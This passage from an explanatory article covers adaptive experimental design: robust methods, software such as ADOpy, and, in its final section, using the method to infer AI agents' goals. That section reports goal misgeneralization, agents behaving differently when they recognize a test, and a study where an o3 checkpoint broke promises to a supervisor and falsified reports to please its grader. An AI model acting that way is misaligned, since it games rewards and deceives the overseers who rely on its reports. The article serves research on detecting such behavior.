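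The researchers tested this on a regression with more extreme values than the model predicted and on a comparison of success rates in two groups that varied more than the model allowed. The best choice of α reduced the typical error relative to the standard method by about 4 percent in the regression and by about a third in the group comparison. In a larger version of the group comparison, with 100 participants, the most cautious setting did worse than the standard method.

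The larger test also shows why a lower average error may not be what the experimenter needs. At the value of α with the lowest error, the method put all 100 participants in one group. This made the estimate for that group very precise but gave no information about the other group, so the experiment could not show which had the higher success rate.

Giving answers less weight does not correct a misleading choice of questions either. In the example with ten questions, raising every likelihood to the power 0.5 would delay model A's win from about 31 answers to about 62 but not prevent it, because ADO would still select only the question that favors model A.

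### Collecting more representative data

Another approach is to keep the questions closer to those the model will eventually be used on. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (Tang, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) divides a wrong model's prediction error into three parts. The first is the error that would remain even with the best possible parameters, and the second is the extra error from estimating the parameters badly. In the example with y = x², these are 1/180 and 5/180, which together make up the full error of 1/30. The third part measures whether the two errors tend to have the same sign and add up, or opposite signs and partly cancel.

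The R-IDeA method multiplies the usual information score by two factors, one favoring designs that make the collected data more representative and another favoring designs where the errors are likely to cancel. In simulations of a regression, a search for sound sources and a drug study, R-IDeA predicted better than both random and standard adaptive designs when the model was wrong.

It is less clear why R-IDeA succeeded. In the sound and drug simulations, it collected the least representative data and still predicted best, which Tang and colleagues attribute to canceling errors. But in the regression, where they fitted a line to a quadratic curve, the third part of the error should be zero, as it is for y = x². R-IDeA still did better there than a version without the canceling factor, so some other property of the method must have helped.

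The advantage also depends on how the model is wrong, which an experimenter rarely knows in advance. Barlas and colleagues included R-IDeA in their drug simulations and found that it made much larger errors than the other methods in the faulty scenarios, even though two of the three researchers had helped develop R-IDeA.

None of these robust methods has been shown to make the choice between rival cognitive models more reliable, because the tests measured parameter estimates or predictions. For telling models apart, a simpler precaution is to choose some questions at random, which the 2022 study suggests as one way to protect against biased designs. Pooling these answers with the rest of the data may change little. In the example with ten questions, model A would still win if a fifth of the questions were random. The experimenter should also analyze the answers to the random questions separately,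 to check whether the winning model predicts them. Model A predicts 60 percent "yes" on the nine neglected questions, but people say "yes" 70 percent of the time. About 100 answers to those questions would be enough to detect that error.

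## Software for running adaptive experiments

Free software now does most of the calculations in ADO, but the main packages for psychological experiments choose questions to estimate the parameters of one model. An experimenter who wants to tell models apart has to add a step that chooses questions for that purpose, and supply the models, the priors and the list of possible questions.

### How ADOpy works

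ADOpy is a Python package from researchers at Seoul National University and Ohio State University. Myung, Pitt and colleagues (2019) explain in *Optimizing the Design of an Experiment using the ADOpy Package* that people can use it without understanding the details of the algorithm, but they aimed their training session at researchers with graduate-level knowledge of Bayesian statistics.

ADOpy has three main parts:

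- A Task names the design variables and the responses. In a discounting experiment, the design variables are two amounts of money and two delays, and the response is a choice.
- A Model names the parameters and contains the user's function for the log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability of a response.
- An Engine combines one task and one model with lists of the values that the designs, parameters and responses can take. It scores the designs and keeps track of the parameter probabilities.

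The experiment is a short loop. The function get_design returns the question with the highest expected information, the user's code presents it and records the answer, and the function update applies Bayes' rule. The sample loop in ADOpy's *Getting Started* repeats this 100 times. get_design can also return a random question, so the same script can run a control group or mix random questions into an adaptive session.

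ADOpy includes three ready-made tasks. One measures psychometric functions, which describe how the chance of a correct answer rises with the strength of a stimulus. Another measures delay discounting, and the third covers choices under risk and ambiguity, where ambiguity means the person does not know the exact probabilities. ADOpy also includes sample code for PsychoPy, a program many psychologists use to present stimuli and record responses.

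For any other task, the user has to write the log-likelihood function, and a mistake there can go unnoticed. For example, ADOpy's own introduction gives a model with the formula b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, but the code below the formula multiplies both b₁ and b₂ by x₁. With that code, x₂ would not affect the predictions, and no answers could separate b₁ from b₂ because only their sum would matter. The function would still return valid probabilities. A simulation would expose the mistake, because b₁ and b₂ would remain uncertain however many questions the simulated person answered.

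### The grid as a prior

The documented inputs to ADOpy's Engine don't include a prior, so the user's list of parameter values serves as one. In ADOpy's *Delay discounting task*, the discount rate k has 50 possible values between 0.00001 and 1, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. Before a participant answers any questions, the engine's estimate of their k is 0.096, the mean of those values with equal weights. If the values were evenly spaced on a linear scale, the initial estimate would be 0.5.

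The estimate cannot go beyond the lowest and highest values in the list. If a person's k is 2, more answers will only push the estimate toward 1, the highest value on this grid. If most of the probability collects at one end of a range, the experimenter should extend the range.

The grid's spacing also limits precision. Neighboring values of k in this example differ by a factor of 1.26, but Ahn and colleagues' experiments with students reduced the uncertainty in k to a factor of about 1.13. A grid for such an experiment needs smaller steps, at least near the values that people are likely to have.

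The update function accepts lists of earlier questions and answers, so an experimenter could load a pilot participant's data before a new session. But the engine would treat the two people as one person with one set of parameter values, which was the problem in the first forgetting experiment.

### What a grid costs

The main table in ADOpy's engine holds a log-likelihood for every combination of design, answer and parameter values. With 1,000 designs, two possible answers, and three parameters with 50 values each, the table has 1,000 × 2 × 50³ = 250 million entries. ADOpy uses four bytes per number by default, so the table takes up 1 gigabyte. The engine also stores the entropy of the answer for every combination of design and parameter values, which adds half a gigabyte.

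A fourth parameter with 50 values would multiply both figures by 50, for a total of 75 gigabytes, which is more memory than most laptops have. With 25 values per parameter instead of 50, the four-parameter version would need less than 5 gigabytes, but its estimates would be coarser.

More detailed answers also require more memory. If the experimenter also records response times and sorts them into 100 intervals, each question has 200 possible answers instead of two. The main table then grows from 1 gigabyte to 100, even with only three parameters.

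Pairs of questions can reveal information that no single question gives, but scoring them takes even more memory. The 1,000 questions form 499,500 pairs, each with four possible combinations of answers. The table would take up about 1,000 gigabytes.

A larger table also lengthens the wait between questions, because the computer has to read the whole table to score the designs. At 10 gigabytes per second, this takes a tenth of a second for the original table and five seconds for the four-parameter one.

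The example in ADOpy's introduction is too large for most computers. It has two design variables and three parameters, each with 100 values, and two possible answers, which makes 20 billion entries, or 80 gigabytes. With 20 values for each variable and parameter, it would need only about 26 megabytes.

### Adding model discrimination

ADOpy's Engine takes one model and maximizes I(Y; Θ), the information that the answer gives about that model's parameters. Users might expect more, because the developers describe ADO for both estimation and discrimination in *Tutorial Session as part of 41st Annual Meeting of Cognitive Science Society*. However, the engine already calculates the quantities that an experimenter needs for discrimination:

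1. Create one engine for each candidate model, with the same designs and responses in all of them.
2. Before each trial, read two results from every engine. One is p(y | d, m), the model's average prediction for each answer, which the package stores as a logarithm under the name marg_log_lik. The other is H(Y | d, m), the entropy of that prediction, under the name ent_marg.
3. Average the predictions over the models, weighting them by the current model probabilities p(m), and calculate the entropy H(Y | d) of the result. The score of a design is U(d) = H(Y | d) − Σ p(m) H(Y | d, m).
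4. Present the design with the highest score. After the answer, multiply each model's probability by the prediction it had made for that answer, and rescale the probabilities to add up to one.
5. Call update on every engine.

The order of the last two steps matters because updating the engines changes each model's predictions. An experimenter who updated the engines first would count the same answer twice. Each model has its own table, and the tables' sizes add up instead of multiplying, so adding a second model usually takes much less memory than adding another parameter.

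One shortcut is to put all the models into a single log-likelihood function and treat the model's identity as another parameter. The engine would then use the total entropy criterion, which also gives high scores to questions that reveal only the models' own parameters.

Sloman and colleagues have published the code for their simulations, which includes ADO for choosing between the power and exponential models of forgetting. An experimenter could start from that code instead of ADOpy. Packages for other fields are less suitable. For example, CAPE-Lab's *MIDDoE*, whose full name includes "discrimination", is for dynamic systems in engineering.

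### Other packages

| Package | Purpose | What the questions are meant to reveal | Computation | Language | Latest release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADOpy | General, with three ready-made tasks | Parameters of one model | Grid | Python | 0.4.1, October 2021 |
| AdaptiveDesignOptimization | General, including models that change during the experiment | Parameters of one model | Grid | Julia | 0.1.4, February 2024 |
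| DARC Toolbox | Delayed and risky rewards | Parameters | Particles, through BADAPTED | Python, with PsychoPy | None on GitHub |
| BADAPTED | Building toolboxes for other tasks | Parameters of one model | Particles | Python | 0.0.3, undated |

AdaptiveDesignOptimization works much like ADOpy but accepts a prior distribution for each parameter, with flat priors as the default. It also allows dynamic models, whose predictions depend on a state that changes from trial to trial, as when a person learns from earlier payouts. ADOpy's documented update rule doesn't fit these models because it assumes that each answer depends only on its question and the parameters.

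The main example in Ecosyste.ms' *AdaptiveDesignOptimization* shows how to keep a grid small. It uses a theory of risky choice with four parameters and tests ten values of each. Each question is a pair of gambles with three outcomes, and there are far too many possible pairs to list. The developer drew 1,000 random pairs, removed those whose payoffs overlapped too little, and gave the program 100 of the rest. With two possible answers to each question, the table of parameter values, questions and answers has only 2 million entries. But the program can find only the best of those 100 pairs, which may be much less informative than the best possible pair.

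The DARC Toolbox, by Vincent and Rainforth, is more specialized and needs less programming. PsychoPy has included it since version 3.2.0, with demonstration experiments that researchers can adapt. The toolbox has six models for delayed rewards, three for risky rewards and one for rewards that are both delayed and risky. They include the exponential, hyperbolic and generalized hyperbolic models, which are three of the six discounting models in Cavagnaro's 2016 experiment. The toolbox can also run several older discounting procedures, which makes it easier to compare adaptive and traditional questions.

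Users of the DARC Toolbox can fit several models to the same person's data at once, but the toolbox's adaptive method selects questions to estimate parameters rather than to separate the models.

The calculations in the toolbox come from BADAPTED, which uses particles, each a complete set of parameter values, instead of a grid. The computer draws many particles from the prior and revises them as answers come in. With 5,000 particles and 1,000 designs, it needs 5 million choice probabilities, which take up about 20 megabytes, whether the model has three parameters or four. However, a model with more parameters usually needs more particles to cover the plausible combinations.

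All of these packages need a formula for the probability of an answer. Models that can only be simulated require other methods, such as BOSMOS by Aushev and colleagues.

### Old releases

Several of these packages have changed little in recent years. According to piwheels' *adopy*, version 0.4.1 of ADOpy came out on 28 October 2021. It was still the newest version on the Python Package Index in late November 2026, although the ADOpy page there has a badge describing the project as actively developed. Version 0.4.0, released in December 2020, changed what the user's model function has to calculate, so scripts written for earlier versions need rewriting. The Julia package is more recent, and Ecosyste.ms lists a further change to its code in October 2024.

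Old code can stop working when the packages it depends on change. The sample code for BADAPTED, for example, stores answers with a function that the data package pandas removed in version 2.0. A user would have to change that line or install an older version of pandas.

Before relying on an old package, an experimenter can test it on a problem with a known answer, such as the earlier question with "yes" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. In ADOpy, the user can define a model whose only parameter is the probability of "yes" and list 0.5 and 0.9 as its possible values. The engine should calculate the question's value as 0.102 nats, or 0.147 bits.

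### A checklist before the first participant

- Candidate models: include every serious rival from the start, as well as a null model of random choice. In ADOpy, a Model without a log-likelihood function is already a null model.
- Priors: plot the average answer that each model predicts for every question. If two models make very different predictions only because of how the grid spaces their parameters, change the spacing. For a short experiment, use a prior based on earlier data if possible.
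- Choice rule: allow for careless mistakes. The sample model in BADAPTED fixes its error rate at 0.01. At that rate, one slip on an easy question can shift the odds by 99 to 1 against the true parameter values. At an error rate of 0.05, the most it can do is 19 to 1.
- Design space: leave out most questions that every model answers the same way, but keep a few to check attention and the assumed noise. Users of the DARC Toolbox can insert their own questions among the adaptive ones.
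- Recovery simulation: run the complete experiment many times with simulated answers from each candidate, and include several plausible populations, as Sloman and colleagues recommend. Run the same simulations with random questions and a good fixed list too. If those do just as well, ADO is not worth the extra work.
- Stopping rule: set a minimum and a maximum number of questions as well as a threshold. If the models and priors are right, an experimenter who stops when one model reaches a probability of 0.99 will be wrong about once in 100 such experiments. A minimum allows time to recover from a wrong prior. A maximum limits fatigue and also the risk, which Sloman and colleagues mention, that a person's parameters will drift during the experiment.

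## Applying the method to hypotheses about an AI agent's goals

An AI agent is a program that chooses its own actions to complete a task, such as finishing a video-game level or fixing a software bug. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, in which good results earn a numerical reward and the rewarded behavior becomes more frequent. A high reward does not show what goal the agent is pursuing, because several goals can produce the same behavior during training. Memory researchers had the same difficulty when they tested people only at delays where the rival forgetting curves nearly coincide.

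### Goals in place of models

To use ADO on an AI agent, an experimenter would replace the candidate models with goal hypotheses, which are proposed accounts of what the agent's behavior aims at. Each hypothesis must be precise enough to give every possible action a probability. For example, "The agent follows the user's stated preference in 90 percent of cases, even when its instructions favor something else" is precise enough to test, while "The agent tries to be helpful" is too vague.

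| Experiment with people | Test of an AI agent |
|---|---|
| Candidate model, such as hyperbolic discounting | Goal hypothesis, such as "seeks the coin" |
| Parameters, such as the discount rate | The agent's competence and its beliefs about its situation |
| Choice rule | Randomness in the agent's actions |
| Design, such as a delay or a pair of gambles | The layout of a level, the wording of a prompt, or information given to the agent |
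| Answer | An action, or a whole sequence of actions |

The table needs to list competence and beliefs separately from goals because either can be mistaken for a goal. An agent that seeks a coin but jumps badly will often miss it. An agent that tries to follow its user's wishes will act against them if it misunderstands them. The experimenter has to average over possible levels of competence and possible beliefs, so a poor prior for competence can make the wrong goal look more likely, as a poor prior for the forgetting rate can with forgetting curves.

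In a small game, a computer can calculate the probabilities by working out how well each action serves a given goal and applying a choice rule such as the logistic rule. No such formula exists for a large language model. An experimenter could instead train separate agents toward each goal and record what they do. The goal hypotheses would then be simulator models.

### A coin at the end of the level

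The standard example comes from Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on CoinRun, a game in which the player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agents generally ran past it to the right end. The agents could still play the game skillfully, but they were pursuing something other than the coin.

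Suppose an experimenter considers two hypotheses about such an agent equally probable: that it seeks the coin, and that it seeks the end of the level. Testing the agent on a level like those in training gives 0 bits of information about which hypothesis is right, because both predict that it will run to the right in the same way.

Now the experimenter moves the coin. The coin hypothesis predicts that the agent will reach the coin with probability 0.9, and the end hypothesis predicts 0.2, since the agent might bump into the coin on its way to the end. The overall probability of reaching the coin is 0.55, which has an entropy of 0.993 bits. Once the goal is known, the average entropy is 0.595 bits. The level therefore gives 0.40 bits of information about the goal, and about four such levels would typically produce a Bayes factor of 100.

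How much a level tells the experimenter about an agent's goal depends on where the coin is. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way got randomly placed coins in 59.13 percent of levels, and a baseline agent got them in 55.50 percent. This is weak evidence that the standard agent was seeking coins, because the small difference could have come from its greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava, and it did run past coins. Suppose a coin-seeking agent would reach the coin 90 percent of the time. If an agent seeking the end of the level would reach it 55.5 percent of the time, a level gives only 0.11 bits of information about which goal the agent has. If the experimenter puts the coin where an end-seeking agent would reach it only 5 percent of the time, the level gives 0.62 bits.

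Uncertainty about competence also lowers the score. Suppose there is a one-half probability that the agent is clumsy, and a clumsy coin-seeker reaches the moved coin only 20 percent of the time. The coin hypothesis now predicts 0.55 on average, and the level that originally scored 0.40 bits scores only 0.10. A few levels like those in training could show whether the agent is clumsy. They would give no information about its goal, but they would make the next level with a moved coin up to four times as informative. Greedy ADO would overlook them, as it overlooked the earlier question that was useful only if asked twice.

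The training data can help set the prior. Langosco and colleagues found that agents learned to seek the coin much more reliably when 2 percent of the training levels had it in a random place. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeated the experiment, agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20 percent of the level later found them anywhere in the level. An experimenter who knows that the coin's position varied during training should therefore start with a higher probability for the hypothesis that the agent seeks the coin.

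"Seeks the end" covers two hypotheses, because the agent might be moving right or heading for the wall where the coin used to be. Langosco and colleagues separated these by making the wall permeable. The agent went through it and kept moving right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. If a wall-seeking agent would go through 5 percent of the time and a right-moving agent 95 percent, the first two cases would already give a Bayes factor of 361 in favor of moving right, and the remaining 112 would have been more useful for testing another question.

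The test also revealed a mismatch between the agent's behavior and its critic, a second component used in training that estimates how much reward each situation will bring. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the wall, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference to those values. Tests of behavior show which goal the agent's actions serve, but another part of the same system may have learned something different.

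An agent may also have no goal that fits its behavior in the new setting. Langosco and colleagues allow for this by comparing goal-directed agents with "devices", which follow a rule without pursuing a goal. The device category serves the same purpose as the null model in the gambling experiment. In a small grid world, they calculated a probability of 0.9999 that a program walking to the goal's old location was goal-directed, and 0.07 for a program that got stuck when its starting point changed.

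### When the agent recognizes a test

A third hypothesis is that the agent seeks the coin only when it takes the level to be a test, and otherwise heads for the end. If the agent recognizes every level with a moved coin as a test, this test-only hypothesis also predicts a 0.9 probability that it reaches the coin. With the three hypotheses equally probable, the level gives 0.36 bits of information, all about whether the end hypothesis is true. If the agent keeps reaching the coin, the coin and test-only hypotheses each approach a probability of one half and stay there.

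If the experimenter had left the test-only hypothesis off the list, the probability of the coin hypothesis would instead approach 1. Separating the two hypotheses requires a level that the agent may not recognize as a test. The table shows how useful such a level is if only these two hypotheses remain and are equally probable.

| Chance that the agent takes the level for a test | Test-only prediction for reaching the coin | Information (bits) |
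|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0 |

The test that is most informative on paper may therefore be a poor choice. Suppose a level with predictions of 0.9 and 0.2 looks so artificial that the agent recognizes it as a test 90 percent of the time. A more ordinary level has predictions of 0.9 and 0.5, but the agent recognizes it only 20 percent of the time. The artificial level is better for separating the coin and end hypotheses, at 0.40 bits against 0.15, but the ordinary level is about thirteen times as informative for separating the coin and test-only hypotheses.

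### Goals that no test can separate

The coin and test-only hypotheses are practical mimics. They predict different behavior in some situations, but the experimenter may be unable to create any of those situations. Exact mimics predict the same behavior in every test of a given kind, so more data or better questions of that kind can't separate them.

Researchers have worked out many exact mimics in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an unknown reward function from behavior. A reward function assigns a number to each state of the world, or to each move between states. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call exact mimicry representational unidentifiability and practical mimicry experimental unidentifiability. They prove that multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same amount to each, leaves the best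 behavior unchanged in every environment with those states. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 are equivalent to 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

If an agent makes errors, its choices cannot distinguish large rewards with a lot of noise from small rewards with little noise. In the logistic rule, the probability of a choice depends only on the product of β and the difference in value. An agent that values the coin at 10 and the end at 0, with β at 0.2, picks the coin with probability 0.88. So does an agent that values them at 1 and 0, with β at 2. The experimenter can remove this ambiguity by fixing a scale, for example by setting the best outcome to 1 and the worst to 0, but the result then cannot show that one agent values the coin more strongly than another.

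A less obvious kind of exact mimicry is potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied as a way of speeding up training. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number to each state, and let γ be the agent's discount factor per step. The shaped reward adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to every move from a state s to a state s′. Along any route, each Φ that one move adds is subtracted by the next move. Only the Φ of the starting state is left, provided that Φ is zero when the task ends, and it is the same for every route.

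In the coin game, suppose one agent gets 10 points for the coin. Another also gains a point for each step toward the coin, loses a point for each step away, and has its net step points cancelled when the level ends. Without discounting, both agents get the same total on any given route, so they rank all routes alike. Nothing the second agent does would distinguish it from the first, though an observer might conclude that it values being near the coin for its own sake. This is also true of noisy agents, because this shaping changes the long-run value of every action available in a state by the same amount.

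*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that when an agent follows a logistic rule with a known amount of noise, its behavior determines the reward except for two kinds of change. One is shaping, and the other moves reward between the possible results of an action without altering the average. For example, giving 10 points for heads and none for tails on a fair coin toss is equivalent to giving 5 points either way.

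More reward functions fit the agent's behavior if it never makes errors. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), such behavior determines the reward only up to changes that keep the same actions optimal. Some noise is therefore useful, because the frequency of errors shows how close two values are. Ambiguity also remains when the agent does not discount exponentially. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) proves that, in tasks of limited length, a modified form of shaping is still undetectable if the agent is noisy and anticipates how its preferences will change.

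An experimenter should treat exact mimics as a single goal hypothesis. If the list contained the coin-seeker, its shaped double and the end-seeker, each with a probability of one third, coin-seeking behavior would start with twice the probability of end-seeking behavior. The two coin-seekers would remain equally probable after any number of tests.

### Choosing environments to reveal a reward

Changing the environment can often break practical mimicry. Amin and Singh give the example of an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square x. Another square, y, may also carry a reward, but the agent would pass through it only when it lay on a shortest path to x. The experimenter can add walls so that x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4. If the agent now goes to y and stays there, y must carry some reward. With a discount factor of 0.8 per step, y must be worth more than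 about 21 percent of x. Adding walls changes the delay before each reward, as a discounting experiment does, except that here the experimenter knows the discount rate and wants to find the rewards.

Amin and Singh show that an experimenter who can build any environment needs very few of them. The experimenter first has the agent choose between pairs of states, keeps the preferred state from each pair, and repeats this until only the best is left. A similar procedure finds the worst. The agent then chooses between each remaining state and a gamble between the best and worst, and the experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent. Many choices fit into one environment, so about 21 environments would be enough to find the rewards of 100 states to within 1 percent of their range. But this assumes that the agent never errs and that the experimenter can see what it would do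 in every state.

Amin and Singh also simulated a more limited experimenter, who could only add walls to a 10-by-10 grid. One square had a reward of 10, five had 1, and the rest had none. Their adaptive method chose mazes expected to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible. After 25 mazes, its largest error for any square averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two random methods, a level the adaptive method had reached after 16 mazes. With a single maze, even the best of many combinations of maze and analysis settings had an error above 5. Most of the improvement therefore came from using several mazes, and choosing them adaptively reduced the error further.

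*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) later found that two environments can be enough when the reward depends on the agent's state and action but not on where the action leads. Shaping a reward of this kind requires using the average Φ of the possible next states. If the experimenter changes how likely each next state is, that average changes and the old shaping no longer fits. Two environments that differ in the right way therefore usually identify the reward, apart from an added constant.

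*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing those environments efficiently. The method infers a reward from the behavior of an expert, such as a person operating a robot. It first goes through all the available environments in turn. Once it has a reasonable estimate of the reward, it picks the environment in which the expert's behavior would reveal most about the parts that are still uncertain. Cavagnaro's discounting experiment had a similar order, with questions for estimation before those for discrimination. The method learned equally useful rewards from as few as a fifth of the demonstrations needed by the methods it was compared with, including an earlier adaptive method from *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). It assumes that the amount of noise in the expert's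 choices is known, and a wrong assumption adds to the error.

All of this work assumes that the reward stays the same when the environment changes. The test-only hypothesis breaks that assumption, because moving the coin may also change whether the agent takes the level for a test. The experimenter can restore the assumption by including whether the agent takes the level for a test as part of the state, but then has to find environments that vary whether it does.

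Several recent methods use mutual information itself. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) uses it to decide which situations a person should demonstrate in a grid world. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a lower bound on the information gained by watching an expert in a state where two hypotheses about the right action conflict. In *auto-psych* (2026), AI agents propose models of how people judge randomness. The agents also choose stimuli by how much information they are expected to give about which model is right, but the participants are human. A search of research preprints found no study that used mutual information to choose tests of a trained AI agent's goals.

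### Does the model follow its grader?

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment on large language models. It tested whether a model does what its users and developers want or what it expects its grader to reward. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's outputs. Training cannot separate these two goals as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior, because both lead to the same actions. The experiment separated them by changing what the model believed about the grader.

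The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, made two copies of a model and continued training each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards double quotation marks in computer code, while users prefer single ones. In the second copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. If the first copy then uses double quotation marks more often than the second, the grader has more influence on the model than users do. The researchers did not put the preferences in a prompt, because the model might disbelieve them or recognize a test.

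The first attempts described only one party's preference at a time and failed. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain coding style, inferred that the leadership would want to obey the law, and adopted the style. The model seemed to be following European law, but only its beliefs about what the leadership wanted had changed. Giving the two parties opposite preferences removed this ambiguity.

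The researchers then checked whether the method could find a known goal. They trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified all three goals correctly. On three other sets of tasks, it found that the version trained to please users slightly favored the grader. Højmark and colleagues suggest that this version had learned its goal poorly and that the original model already favored the grader. Both are plausible, and training did shift the results toward users. Still, on those tasks the method cannot reliably tell a weak preference for users from a preference for the grader.

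The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding-style features, six pairs of parties and two directions. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence over the other parties grew during training, while the gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little.

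They also tested whether a model would keep a promise. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its task only by using that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise in about 300 attempts per condition.

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
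| Late | 87% | 9% |

According to the documents in both conditions, OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late checkpoint therefore mostly did what it believed the grader would reward, against its developer's stated wishes. The gap between the two conditions was about 4.2 in log-odds for the late checkpoint and 0.75 for the early one. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, produced a similar pattern.

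Two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on programming tests provided a further check. After this training, the average shift toward the grader on one style feature rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. Redwood had independently judged that, of the two, gpt-oss-120b learned to seek reward more strongly.

These experiments used a fixed design. ADO might have made many of the 144 training runs on o3 unnecessary, because some comparisons could reveal very little. On one set of tasks, for instance, the Kimi models almost never used one of the coding styles, so the results for that feature were very uncertain. To score a comparison in advance, the experimenter would need a predicted rate under each hypothesis, and could get rough predictions from models trained toward known goals.

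The score would also have to allow for beliefs that don't always affect a model's choices. Højmark and colleagues found that models did not always recall the documents while working on a task. Suppose a model follows its preferred party whenever it recalls the documents and otherwise picks each style half the time. With 80 percent recall, one answer gives 0.53 bits about whether the grader or the user is the preferred party. With 20 percent recall, it gives 0.03 bits, and a small gap in the model's choices could easily be mistaken for indifference to the grader.

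The experiment does not distinguish between one pair of goals. A model might seek the grader's approval for its own sake, or because approval protects another aim, for example by preventing further changes to the model. Both goals predict the same behavior as long as the grader has influence over the model. In a game, an experimenter can test whether an agent values something only as a means by making it useless. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests with keys in levels where keys were scarce. When keys outnumbered chests, the agent kept collecting keys it could not use. An equivalent test for a language model would have to convince it that no grader has influence over it any more.

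### Asking a model what it prefers

*Utility Engineering* (2025) took a more direct approach, asking 23 language models to choose between pairs of 500 written outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10 percent. The researchers assumed that the utility of each outcome varies from one answer to the next around an average μ with variance σ². The probability of preferring x to y is then

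P(x over y) = N( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) )

where N is the cumulative normal distribution. This is a choice rule with its own noise parameters, and it has the usual ambiguity of scale, since doubling every μ and every σ changes nothing.

The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so the researchers chose which ones to ask about adaptively. After an initial random set, their method picked pairs whose estimated utilities were close together and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons. It was more accurate than random selection for the same number of questions. But it did not calculate how much information each question was expected to provide. Two outcomes can have similar utilities because the AI is indifferent between them, and asking again then teaches the experimenter little. The method also estimates preferences within one model of choice and does not compare hypotheses about goals.

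The largest models had fairly consistent preferences, and their probability of a cycle, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x, fell below 1 percent. When the researchers asked open questions instead, these models chose the option with the highest estimated utility more than 60 percent of the time. The estimates therefore partly predict behavior outside the original format, but a substantial share of the answers did not match them.

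The study also tested delay discounting. Each model chose between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after 1 to 60 months. The researchers estimated the future amount that each model treated as equal to $1,000 now, then fitted exponential and hyperbolic curves to these estimates. For GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, the hyperbolic curve fitted closely and the exponential curve fitted poorly. The hyperbolic curve generally fitted more capable models better.

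This is weaker evidence for hyperbolic discounting than it may seem. The analysis compared only two curves, although describing people's choices often requires others, and it left out models that answered inconsistently. Every question included an immediate reward, so none tested whether preferences reverse when both rewards move into the future. A discount rate that varies between answers can also make choices look hyperbolic, as it can in people.

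The researchers conclude that hyperbolic models place considerable weight on the future, but that weight depends on the discount rate as well as the shape of the discount curve. A hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.5 per month values a reward 60 months away at 3 percent of its full value, while an exponential discounter with a rate of 0.02 per month values it at 30 percent.

An adaptive design would have concentrated on the questions where the curves disagree, such as a choice between $1,000 now and $5,700 in 60 months. The delayed payment is worth about $1,400 now under a hyperbolic curve with k = 0.05 per month, which predicts waiting, but only about $700 under an exponential curve with a rate of 0.035 per month, which predicts taking the $1,000.

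### What changes when the participant is an AI agent

People get tired, remember earlier questions and can take part for only an hour or two, but an experimenter can return an AI agent to the same saved state before every test, so one answer does not affect the next. The experimenter therefore doesn't need to pool results from different participants, a practice that spoiled the first forgetting experiment. Resetting the agent also makes it practical to plan pairs of tests, repeat a promising comparison hundreds of times and run a random control group alongside the adaptive one.

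ADO is also less necessary when answers are quick to collect. If a model answers a short question in a second, the experimenter can often ask every question on the list. ADO is more useful when each test takes a lot of time or effort, for example because it requires a new training run, hours of work by the agent or a scenario written by hand.

The experimenter can also check the whole procedure on agents trained to pursue known goals. In studies of people, this check is possible only in simulation. But Højmark and colleagues warn that a small amount of extra training may give their test models a superficial habit instead of a deep preference, so a procedure that works on such models may still fail on goals that arise over a long training run.

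Repeating one prompt can create false confidence, because a small change in wording may change the answer. Suppose the probability of a certain choice averages 0.5 across wordings, with a standard deviation of 0.15. A thousand answers to one wording give a precise estimate for that wording, but their standard error as an estimate of the average across wordings is about 0.15. Spreading the thousand answers over 50 wordings, with 20 answers each, reduces the standard error to about 0.026. The experimenter should include variation between wordings in the model, much like differences between people.

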